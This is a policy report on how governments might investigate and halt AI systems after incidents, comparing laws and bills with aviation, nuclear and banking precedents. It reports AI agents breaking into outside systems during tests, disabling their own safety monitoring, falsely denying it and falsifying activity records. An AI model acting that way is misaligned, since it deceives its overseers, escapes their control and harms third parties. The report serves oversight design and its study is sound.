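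The outside researchers also got better evidence by questioning what OpenAI gave them. OpenAI first provided about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and provided almost 1,200 records, some of which overlapped with the first set. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. NRC staff made no such check on FirstEnergy's selected video footage before dropping the Davis-Besse order.

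### What it could not examine

METR's researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. They could not query the main model because OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using it too. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims.

The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, almost all about the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The inquiry covered the period that included the advice of June 27 and the restart of July 7, but assessing them was outside its scope.

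This division of work resembles the one at Crandall Canyon, where a separate team led by retired managers reviewed MSHA's own decisions. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, but it kept the review of its own decisions in-house. That is the strongest sign of possible defensive bias in the case, though a six-day inquiry could not cover everything.

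OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

METR wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. OpenAI did not have to press its case to have this effect, since any investigator who depends on invitations has a reason to be gentle. The NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board can demand evidence, so they do not depend on companies being willing to invite them back.

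Another weakness was that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, read most of the records. The researchers used it because many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying and sometimes played down deceptive behaviour. They noticed no lies but could not rule them out.

### Three shorter cases

Anthropic also investigated its own models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it examined four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had still behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.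 It found no attempt at concealment. The verdict was fairly self-critical, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and it also ran the models and could decide whether to keep using them.

The Australian government had no chance to investigate or stop an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare data portal in June 2026, because it did not hear of the breach until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Whatever the law required OpenAI to report, neither a combined body nor a separate investigator could have acted during those months without a notice from the company or an alarm at the portal. The delay is consistent with either a wish to avoid blame or slow detection like that in the Hugging Face case.

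In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might merely have been too persistent, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The company both investigated the incidents and controlled the agents, so it also decided whether they could keep running before anyone knew the cause. An outside investigator would have had to explain the same behavior with less knowledge of the system.

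## How do AI laws and bills divide investigation from the power to stop?

AI laws that let a public authority stop a system usually let the same authority investigate it, as in the European Union and Korea. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let one department investigate an incident, order a stop and rule on the first appeal. California and New York collect incident reports but give no official the power to halt a model.

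None of these governments has created an independent AI investigator like the NTSB. Perez points out that airlines can rely on an accident investigator independent of both the airlines and the manufacturers, and finds no equivalent for AI.

The table compares the main laws and two bills by who investigates, who can order a stop and who reviews that order.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who investigates | Who can order a stop | Who reviews the stop |
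|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force, applying in stages | The provider and national authorities | National authorities | European Commission and courts |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | The provider and the Commission's AI Office | The Commission | EU courts |
| Korea's two framework acts | In force | Minister of Science and ICT | The minister or, in an emergency, the head of any central agency | Courts |
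| Vietnam's AI law | In force | The provider; state agencies can require a reassessment | State agencies | Courts |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No public body assigned | Nobody | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No public body assigned | Nobody | – |
| US consumer protection law | In force | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC, or a court at its request | Federal courts |
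| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, not passed | Homeland Security | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and a federal appeals court |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, not passed | Outside auditors | Nobody | – |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, and for general-purpose models, including those that frontier developers build.

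National authorities oversee high-risk systems, but the provider, the company that supplies the system, investigates first. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. A business that uses the system must suspend its use if it suspects a danger. After a serious incident, the business must tell the provider before the authority. The provider can therefore start preparing its explanation before the authority knows about the incident. Perez recommends that businesses tell both at once.

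Providers must design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can halt them with a stop button or something similar, but no public authority can use it. An authority that finds a system breaking the rules orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. If the company fails to act, the authority must itself restrict the system. The authority therefore combines investigation with the power to stop a system, though its usual procedure is much slower than the FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX.

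The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office evaluates the models, so the Commission is also a combined body. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a suspected danger, but it depends on the Commission to get access to a company's model.

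General-purpose models do not need the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission has no earlier approval to defend. But if the scientists warned about a model and the Commission left it on the market, a later investigation by the AI Office would have to examine that decision.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI. EU law did not require an outside investigation or require OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers.

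### Korea, Vietnam and China

Under Korea's AI framework act, in force since January 2026, the Minister of Science and ICT can investigate a company suspected of violating certain safety duties and then order it to stop the violation. An older Korean law on digital services allows faster action by letting the head of any central government agency order an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient can refuse the order only with good cause.

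Perez doubts that the older power would work in a real emergency, because so many officials hold it and no organisation coordinates them. Each agency might wait for another to act. Several agencies with the power to stop a system may not stop it any faster if none of them is responsible for watching it.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires companies to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

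China's 2026 rules for chatbots with humanlike personalities require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Perez found no other law in force that specifies what evidence a company must preserve when it stops a system. These rules could help an investigator, but they cover consumer services, not the underlying models.

### California and New York

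California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours to an office in the Department of Financial Services. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in either state have 24 hours to tell an authority that could respond, such as the police.

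The state attorney general, a separate official, can seek civil penalties from a developer that fails to report. Neither law specifies what the office that receives a report should do with it. Both laws differ from the separated model because they require no public investigator to establish the cause and give no agency the power to stop the system. Outsiders would struggle to establish the cause themselves, since both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws.

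The reporting threshold can also exclude events that investigators would want to study. Both states count a model's deception of its developer as a critical incident if the deception undermines the developer's controls or monitoring and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". They exclude deception during a test designed to provoke it. GovAI reports that California officials judged the Hugging Face breach below the state's threshold.

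From 2027 to 2030, Connecticut can approve up to five independent organisations to carry out voluntary assessments of whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Litigants can use evidence from these assessments in certain injury and property-damage suits, but the state generally cannot use it in civil or administrative enforcement. NTSB conclusions have almost the opposite protection, as they are inadmissible in damages suits but available to regulators. Connecticut's rule may encourage developers to be candid with inspectors if they fear the state more than private plaintiffs, but it may also leave the state unable to act on the best evidence of a danger.

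### Federal powers that already exist

Congress has not passed a law on stopping AI systems. The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on export controls. An executive order signed a week earlier had given AI security work to five senior officials without naming a leader. Its voluntary testing programme gives the government up to 30 days with a model before wider release, but the order ruled out using the programme as a basis for compulsory licensing. In September President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and outside audits but not halting a system. In October the White House task force called for immediate disclosure, which could give officials earlier warning but would not settle who could order a stop.

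The FTC already both investigates violations of consumer protection law and enforces it. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had subpoenaed both companies in an investigation that began that summer. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency was using its power over unfair or deceptive practices.

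The FTC has stopped AI products. It made Everalbum delete its models, and in 2024 it obtained a court order, with Rite Aid's agreement, that barred the pharmacy chain from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Perez notes that the FTC relied on both companies' sworn statements that they had deleted the models, because an outsider cannot easily check whether copies remain.

The FTC can act against the employer of an engineer who tells it about a failed safeguard. Its inquiry may also be narrower than a safety investigator's, because the FTC has to consider whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. An AI agent's attack on another company may have little to do with what the developer told its customers.

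Some Republicans want agencies to use these existing powers before Congress creates new ones. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) describes a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2 at which Representative Eric Burlison cited laws against hacking, fraud and theft. He also warned that developing a rule could take two or three years, and by then the technology might look entirely different. But the main federal hacking law fits the recent incidents poorly, because a conviction requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the cases nobody had asked the agent to break in.

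Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the committee that people had still designed the test environments, issued the passwords and supervised the runs. He argued that the law could hold them responsible for doing so carelessly. Holding them responsible would punish a bad decision after an incident, but it would not give an agency the power to stop a running AI agent.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

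Perez's survey covers forty AI laws, standards and company policies. Seven have binding requirements about stopping: the EU AI Act, Korea's two laws, Vietnam's law, two Chinese regulations and a California law on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and the older Korean one deal with halting a running system. The other four provide for suspending a service or withdrawing permission to use it. The survey understates what governments can do because Perez did not count general enforcement powers or laws about older activities, such as vehicle codes. Governments have stopped AI systems using export controls and consumer protection law, neither of which mentions AI.

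Perez also studied what happened in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez set aside 80 to develop the method, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the rest by what had stopped each system or could have stopped it. Perez excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

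Nobody stopped the system in 972 of those cases, or 80 percent. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In the other 241 cases, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government bodies ordered 58 stops, and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud companies cut off access 34 times, and automatic cut-offs stopped the system 32 times.

Someone could have used an existing means of stopping the system in 340 of the 972 unstopped cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

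The pattern reversed for agentic systems, which pursue goals over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of 35 such cases, and legal authority in only 5. A shutdown order might therefore achieve little unless the law also requires developers to build a way to carry it out. But 15 of the 30 cases involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier models.

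The classifications are also uncertain. In about 80 percent of cases, the two models agreed on what had stopped a system, and in about 60 percent they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 1 is perfect. Perez notes that this measure can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and 5 needed correcting.

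Perez classified harms from deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as legal gaps, although reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible either. This rule had a large effect on the results. A researcher who gave the technical obstacle more weight would find fewer cases in which only the law was missing.

The database mostly records things that went wrong, so it cannot be used to measure how often officials are overcautious and stop safe systems. People are also less likely to report a stop that prevents all harm, which makes stops look rarer than they are.

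### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Perez describes the AI Kill Switch Act as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. A draft dated ten days earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sets out the powers in detail. Its main emergency provisions match Perez's description of the introduced bill.

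The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a new model until at least the year after its release. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had earned nothing in 2025. The Secretary of Homeland Security could avoid this exemption by treating a company's whole product line as one technology, or by changing the definition in the annual update that the bill requires.

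Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it. These reports may come too late to support an emergency order, so Homeland Security would often need another source of warning.

The Secretary could order a stop after determining that a covered incident had occurred. He would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, and would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could veto the order. The order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary could restrict one dangerous use instead of withdrawing the whole model.

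After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating data, so investigators could still rerun the incident. It would also notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then check compliance through an audit, inspection or forensic review.

The same department could issue subpoenas, question witnesses under oath and investigate in the United States and abroad. It could fine companies up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The bill exempts confidential submissions from public-records laws, but no safe harbour stops the department from using them against the company. A company that voluntarily disclosed its own violation could at most receive a smaller fine.

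A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the stop would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The draft does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer.

Homeland Security would not approve models for release, so it would have less reason than the FAA to defend a dangerous product. The weakness of this arrangement is that the official who ordered a stop would also judge the first appeal, and could keep the system off by doing nothing. Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary, so a stop would end if the agency did nothing. Unlike the bill, Perez would also require each order to state the conditions for a restart.

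The bill offers less protection against developers persuading officials before an order is issued. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on each order issued, but not on an order the department drafted and then dropped. If a developer privately talked officials out of a stop, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse, the bill would not require them to record their reasons.

An order to the developer might also fail to stop an agent completely. The model may run on one company's servers while the program that directs it runs on another's. If the developer cuts off the model, instructions the model has already sent can still take effect. Perez found that neither this bill nor any law in force covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent depends on.

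### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. It covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test.

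Some of the agents' behaviour would otherwise have fitted the definition, which covers a system that conceals its actions from a monitor, subverts a monitoring mechanism or pursues a goal its developer did not intend, even without a death or a $100 million loss. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their activity records, and the agents also went beyond their assigned task.

The government could argue that the agents left the test when they entered Hugging Face's systems. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and another company's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and that its test was still running. A court might accept either reading, and Homeland Security would have had to win that argument while the attack was under way.

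The bill also may not cover OpenAI's unreleased research model, because it applies to technology that a company makes available to others. The test also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released, but so recently that the question about the previous year's revenue would have come up.

The testing exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers deliberately put models in situations where they might resist a shutdown, and having to report every failed test could discourage this testing. A narrower exclusion could cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. In the water-utility case, officials could then investigate the break-in and consider whether the version on sale had the same fault.

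### Other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) focuses on collecting information. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that it would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. It also covers incident reporting. According to Perez, the AI Kill Switch Act is the only proposal in Congress that addresses stopping a running system, which implies that the FRONTIER Act does not.

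As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could make it harder for states to close the gaps in their own reporting laws. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a revised outline that would preserve state laws offering more protection. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not yet released the new text.

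The cyber and AI review board that a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed in November may come closer to separating investigation from the power to stop. The lawmakers also want safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies, according to DiMolfetta. The board's value as an investigator would depend on whether it could compel evidence and whether an administration could dismiss its members, both of which were weaknesses of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

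Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) aims to improve the tracking of AI safety and security incidents. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican have outlined a SAFE AI Act that would make developers publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. CyberScoop reports that it would also create channels for developers to work with the government and outside researchers.

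None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu hoped to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends in January, but it was still in committee in late November. When the new Congress begins, he will join the leadership of a Democratic majority that has promised to investigate AI companies.

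### One agency or independent investigators?

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes giving one government agency a role in every stage after an incident. Before release, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that its system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm.

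Suppose a developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur find and exploit a serious software flaw. If a user showed that it could, the developer would have to notify the agency within 24 hours, even if no one had carried out an attack. This requirement would cover many near misses that the AI Kill Switch Act would exclude. But which incidents were reportable would depend on what the developer had claimed, so a vague argument might produce fewer of them.

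The agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate, then investigate the cause with extensive access to the system. It could require all relevant developers, including those not involved in the incident, to make the resulting security improvements. The NTSB would have to leave imposing that requirement to a regulator.

Ortega justifies these powers by comparing AI with nuclear power, dangerous biological research and aviation. The aviation comparison supports each power but not combining them, because it relies on investigations by one agency, the NTSB, and rule-making by another, the FAA. Nuclear power is a closer precedent for giving one agency both powers, and the NRC's conduct at Davis-Besse shows the risk of doing so. Ortega's proposal also covers only publicly released systems, so it would not have applied to the 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests.

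GovAI wants the law to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, and to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Governments would specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. The tracing rule might have helped Hugging Face identify the source of the July attack sooner. GovAI also proposes testing a safe harbour for early, candid reports. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them.

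These recommendations cover reporting, investigation and repair, so a government that adopted them would still have to decide who could order a shutdown. Congress could combine them with the AI Kill Switch Act, so that independent investigators would explain the causes of incidents while Homeland Security kept its emergency power. Unless Congress also changed the appeal process, the Secretary would still be the first to decide appeals against his own orders.

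## What arrangements lie between one body and two?

Several existing arrangements limit the harm that investigation and enforcement can do to each other without fully separating or combining them. US agencies put internal walls between the staff who investigate a case and the officials who decide it. US bank law requires regulators to act when a bank's finances cross a numerical threshold. In Britain, an outside chairman oversaw two regulators' inquiry into the Buncefield explosion. Where the powers are already separate, investigators can issue urgent recommendations before they know the full cause of an accident.

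Each design has weaknesses, but an AI oversight law could combine parts of them. An enforcer could order a short stop, a separate investigator could take over the evidence, and people who had neither cleared the system nor ordered the stop could decide whether to restart it.

### Walls inside an agency

The U.S. Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 assigns prosecuting and judging to different people within an agency instead of splitting the agency. The Supreme Court explained in a 1950 deportation case that one of the Act's main purposes was to stop the same person from doing both. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it, or a factually related one, except openly as a witness or lawyer. The official who hears the evidence may not work under an investigator or privately consult one side about disputed facts.

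In the water-utility case, an engineer who had copied the developer's logs could testify at a hearing on withdrawing the model, but could not privately advise the official who would decide.

The rule has gaps that would matter for an AI agency. It covers only formal hearings that another law requires, so an emergency order could fall outside it. It exempts applications for initial licences, which are a kind of clearance. It also exempts the heads of the agency, who can approve an investigation and later rule on the result.

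The U.S. Constitution generally allows the same officials to investigate a case and then decide it. The Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) concerned a Wisconsin medical board that investigated a doctor and then scheduled its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court blocked the hearing, but the justices unanimously reversed. They presumed that officials are honest, and saw no great risk that board members would be too "psychologically wedded" to their accusations to drop them. They based this on earlier cases rather than on evidence about how such boards behave.

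In one of those cases, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated accidents before the NTSB existed, named pilot error as the probable cause of an air crash and then heard the pilot's appeal against a suspension. In 1962 an appeals court ruled that the board's doing both was constitutional, partly because Congress had ordered it to investigate.

The justices noted in *Withrow* that officials who review their own earlier decisions pose a different problem, which the Wisconsin board did not face. An AI agency would face it if the same officials ordered a stop and later decided whether to lift it. The first appeal under the AI Kill Switch Act goes to the Secretary who issued the order, which raises the same concern.

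In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter rule for individual judges. As Philadelphia's district attorney in the 1980s, Ronald Castille had approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost thirty years later, as the state's chief justice, he refused to step aside and joined a ruling that reinstated Williams's death sentence. The Court held that a judge may not hear a case after "significant, personal involvement" as a prosecutor in a critical decision about it, because the judge might unknowingly want to vindicate that decision. It found a violation whether or not Castille's vote was decisive, because he could have influenced his colleagues.

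A similar rule for AI could bar anyone who had approved a clearance or a stop from deciding on a restart, while letting the rest of the agency take part. The Wisconsin board adopted a simple version after the lower court's ruling, in which one member was assigned to investigate each new case and the others had no contact with the investigation.

Both Supreme Court cases were about fairness to the person facing punishment. If an agency is reluctant to stop a model because the agency itself cleared it, the developer has no reason to complain, and the people at risk may have no hearing at which to object. A law meant to prevent this defensive bias would therefore also have to cover decisions not to stop a model.

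Walls can also fail by accident. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, brings some cases before its own judges. For several years, a badly configured database let support staff in its enforcement division open confidential memos from the lawyers who advised the commissioners on those cases. A review by the SEC (2023) found that staff had opened case-specific memos in 28 pending cases and only general procedural memos in 61 others. It found no evidence that this had influenced enforcement staff's decisions in the 28 cases. But the SEC's general counsel supervised the review, and the lawyers who wrote the memos worked in the general counsel's office.

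The SEC dismissed 42 cases involved in the leak, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Mix-Up Leads It to Drop Cases Tied to KPMG Cheating, Cochran* (2023). An AI agency could likewise lose a sound shutdown order because of a leak, even if the leak had no effect on the decision.

### Triggers that force a decision

In the 1980s US regulators often let failing banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. One possible motive, based on Boot and Thakor's model, is that closing a bank can expose its regulator's earlier mistakes. In 1991 Congress limited this discretion with a scheme called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to impose tougher restrictions on a bank as its capital falls. Capital is roughly what the bank would have left after paying its debts.

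The last threshold is capital of 2 percent of the bank's assets. Under the U.S. Code, once a bank falls that low, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes control of the bank. The regulator can choose another course only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees and the regulator records why that course would work better. The exception expires after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new written decision.

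If the bank's capital is still too low about nine months after it crossed the threshold, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets several tests of recovery and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC certify that they do not expect it to fail. The FDIC regulates some banks itself, so its agreement is not always an independent check.

These rules allow delay but make officials justify it at the time. The NRC, by contrast, let Davis-Besse run and did not record its reasons until a year after the decision. If a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, bank law also requires the regulator's inspector general to report within six months on how the regulator supervised the bank.

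Regulators closed banks sooner after 1991, judging by how much capital the banks had left. Balla, Fessenden and colleagues (2015), in *Did Banking Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, compared bank failures in two crises. Banks that failed between 1986 and 1992 had average capital of about −2 percent of assets in the quarter before failure, so regulators had typically let them become insolvent before closing them. For failures between 2007 and 2013, the average was about 1.5 percent.

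Despite earlier closure, the FDIC's losses rose from 14 percent of the failed banks' assets in the first crisis to 24 percent in the second. Balla and colleagues suggest that property prices fell so fast that banks' accounts overstated what their assets were worth. The second crisis was also much more severe, so the comparison cannot isolate the law's effect.

GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) found that more than 80 percent of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. Regulators often took no enforcement action, or waited until just before the bank failed or crossed a capital threshold. *When time is not on our side* (Cole and White, 2017) estimates that delays in closing 433 banks between 2007 and 2014 cost up to $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the total cost of closing them. That figure depends on the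 alternative closure rule used for comparison.

The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, concluded that regulators had applied the triggers appropriately but that relying on capital had inherent limits. Regulators can also influence the capital figure by pressing a bank to admit that its loans have lost value. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that stricter supervision during the financial crisis made banks recognise more losses. It also made closures faster and more likely and lowered the FDIC's costs, although it could reduce lending. The 1991 law therefore left regulators with discretion over how hard to look for losses.

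AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio. A trigger such as "an agent entered an outside system without permission" would be easier to check than "the model is dangerous", but developers would still argue about what counted as permission. A crude trigger could also shut down a safe product because of a mistake in a test. A more sensible trigger would require the enforcer to sign a decision within a fixed time, and to give written reasons if it chose not to act.

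### An outside chairman at Buncefield

The Buncefield depot exploded in 2005 after a gauge stuck and a separate safety switch failed, letting petrol overflow from a tank. The two agencies that had regulated the depot supplied the investigators, but Lord Newton led a supervising board that included independent experts as well as officials from both agencies.

The board published progress reports within months and a final report in 2008. It also had to pass urgent safety information to other fuel depots without waiting for the inquiry to end. Its main protection against defensive bias was its written duty to examine the two regulators' own conduct. MSHA's reviewers at Upper Big Branch interpreted a similar duty too narrowly.

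The Buncefield board had an outside chairman but still relied on the regulators' staff for evidence. The regulators were also preparing prosecutions, and they did not publish a full account of the underlying causes until 2011, after the court cases had ended. The outside chairman did not remove the conflict between explaining the accident to the public and protecting the criminal case.

A similar board would cost little to add to a combined AI agency because it would not need a second technical staff. But its members would need the right to demand original records. METR's researchers received a much fuller set of records from OpenAI only after pointing out gaps in the first set.

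### Urgent recommendations

An investigator that cannot order a shutdown can still prompt an enforcer to act quickly. On October 31, 1994, an ATR 72 airliner crashed in icy weather at Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. A week later the NTSB urged the FAA to keep ATR aircraft out of known icing conditions. The FAA imposed a ban on December 9 and lifted it in January under new operating procedures. The NTSB did not finish its accident report until July 1996.

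The NTSB also issued urgent recommendations long before its final report on the January 2025 collision near Washington. It had found more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. It recommended banning helicopters from part of one route whenever certain runways were in use. The FAA had already restricted helicopters there after the crash, so the recommendation mainly helped make a temporary restriction permanent.

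Urgent recommendations counter defensive bias by making an enforcer's inaction public. They also make private persuasion harder, because the enforcer has to explain why it disagrees with a published warning. But they don't guarantee a fast response. The ATR aircraft flew for another month before the FAA's ban, and a similar delay could be disastrous if an AI agent were attacking other companies. An AI law could require the enforcer to respond within 24 hours and identify any facts it disputes.

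### A timed sequence for AI

Perez describes the staged return of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as a "structured reopening" based on evidence, something existing laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. But the Commerce Department both imposed and lifted the restrictions. A law could set out similar stages in advance and have different people make each decision.

| Time | Who acts | What they do |
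|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of a report | Enforcer | Orders the narrowest stop that would contain the suspected danger, or explains in writing why none is needed |
| Within 24 hours of that decision | Separate investigator | Takes copies of the original logs, the model version and the software environment |
| Five days after receiving the evidence | Separate investigator | Reports preliminary facts and issues any urgent recommendations |
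| Seven days after receiving the evidence | Restart panel | Lifts, narrows or extends any stop, with written reasons |
| Within a year | Separate investigator | Reports on the causes and on the clearance, stop and restart decisions |

The enforcer would need only reasonable grounds to suspect a danger, such as the similarities between crashes that led the FAA to ground the 737 MAX. Its order would be provisional, so lifting it a week later need not look like an admission of error. If the enforcer left the system running, the investigator could still issue an urgent recommendation, which the enforcer would have to answer.

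The restart panel would exclude anyone who had worked on the clearance or the stop. It could extend a stop by up to 30 days at a time, and each extension would list what the developer had to prove before a restart. As in bank law, an extension would expire unless the panel made a new decision.

With an automatic expiry date, a developer could benefit from handing over evidence late, so the seven days would begin only when the investigator confirmed that it had the original records.

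The sequence would also depend on technical and legal powers that many governments lack. Perez proposes requiring companies to maintain a way to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it. Perez would also give the government emergency authority over the infrastructure agents run on, and give independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence behind a stop.

### When hours matter

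The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of the sequence. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, 2026, two days after discovering a security problem, and its agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

If OpenAI had been obliged to report the problem by July 6, and the enforcer had stopped the tests that day, the stop would have lasted at least until July 13. The investigator might have found the records from May showing that agents had exchanged messages and reached the internet, and the restart panel could have asked whether the repair addressed that behaviour. The panel might still have approved a flawed repair, but it would have had no testing schedule to protect.

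Separate bodies would not have delayed the stop, because the enforcer would have acted alone. The panel would have needed time to learn about the case, but the agents would have been offline during that time.

The sequence would have helped much less once the attack had begun. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were in its systems, and OpenAI did not make the connection until July 20. An authority cannot send a shutdown order to a developer it has not identified. At that point, fast reporting and a way to trace agents would have mattered more than how the government divided its powers.

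### When the evidence is contested

Suppose the enforcer in the water-utility case has ordered the developer to cut off the network tools in the version on sale. The agent's written reasoning suggests it mistook the utility for part of the exercise. The developer argues that the version on sale would therefore never attack a real company. This explanation may be true, but the agent wrote the evidence for it, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their activity records.

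The investigator could compare the agent's logs with the utility's log-in records, which the developer and its agent could not alter as easily. It could also repeat the test with clear signs that the target was real. If the agent attacked anyway, the developer's explanation would be much less convincing. If the results were mixed, the panel could restore network access only for customers whose systems limited what the agent could reach.

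A neutral panel would be especially useful when the evidence is incomplete, because officials defending their own decision to clear or stop an AI system might disregard a moderately reliable finding.

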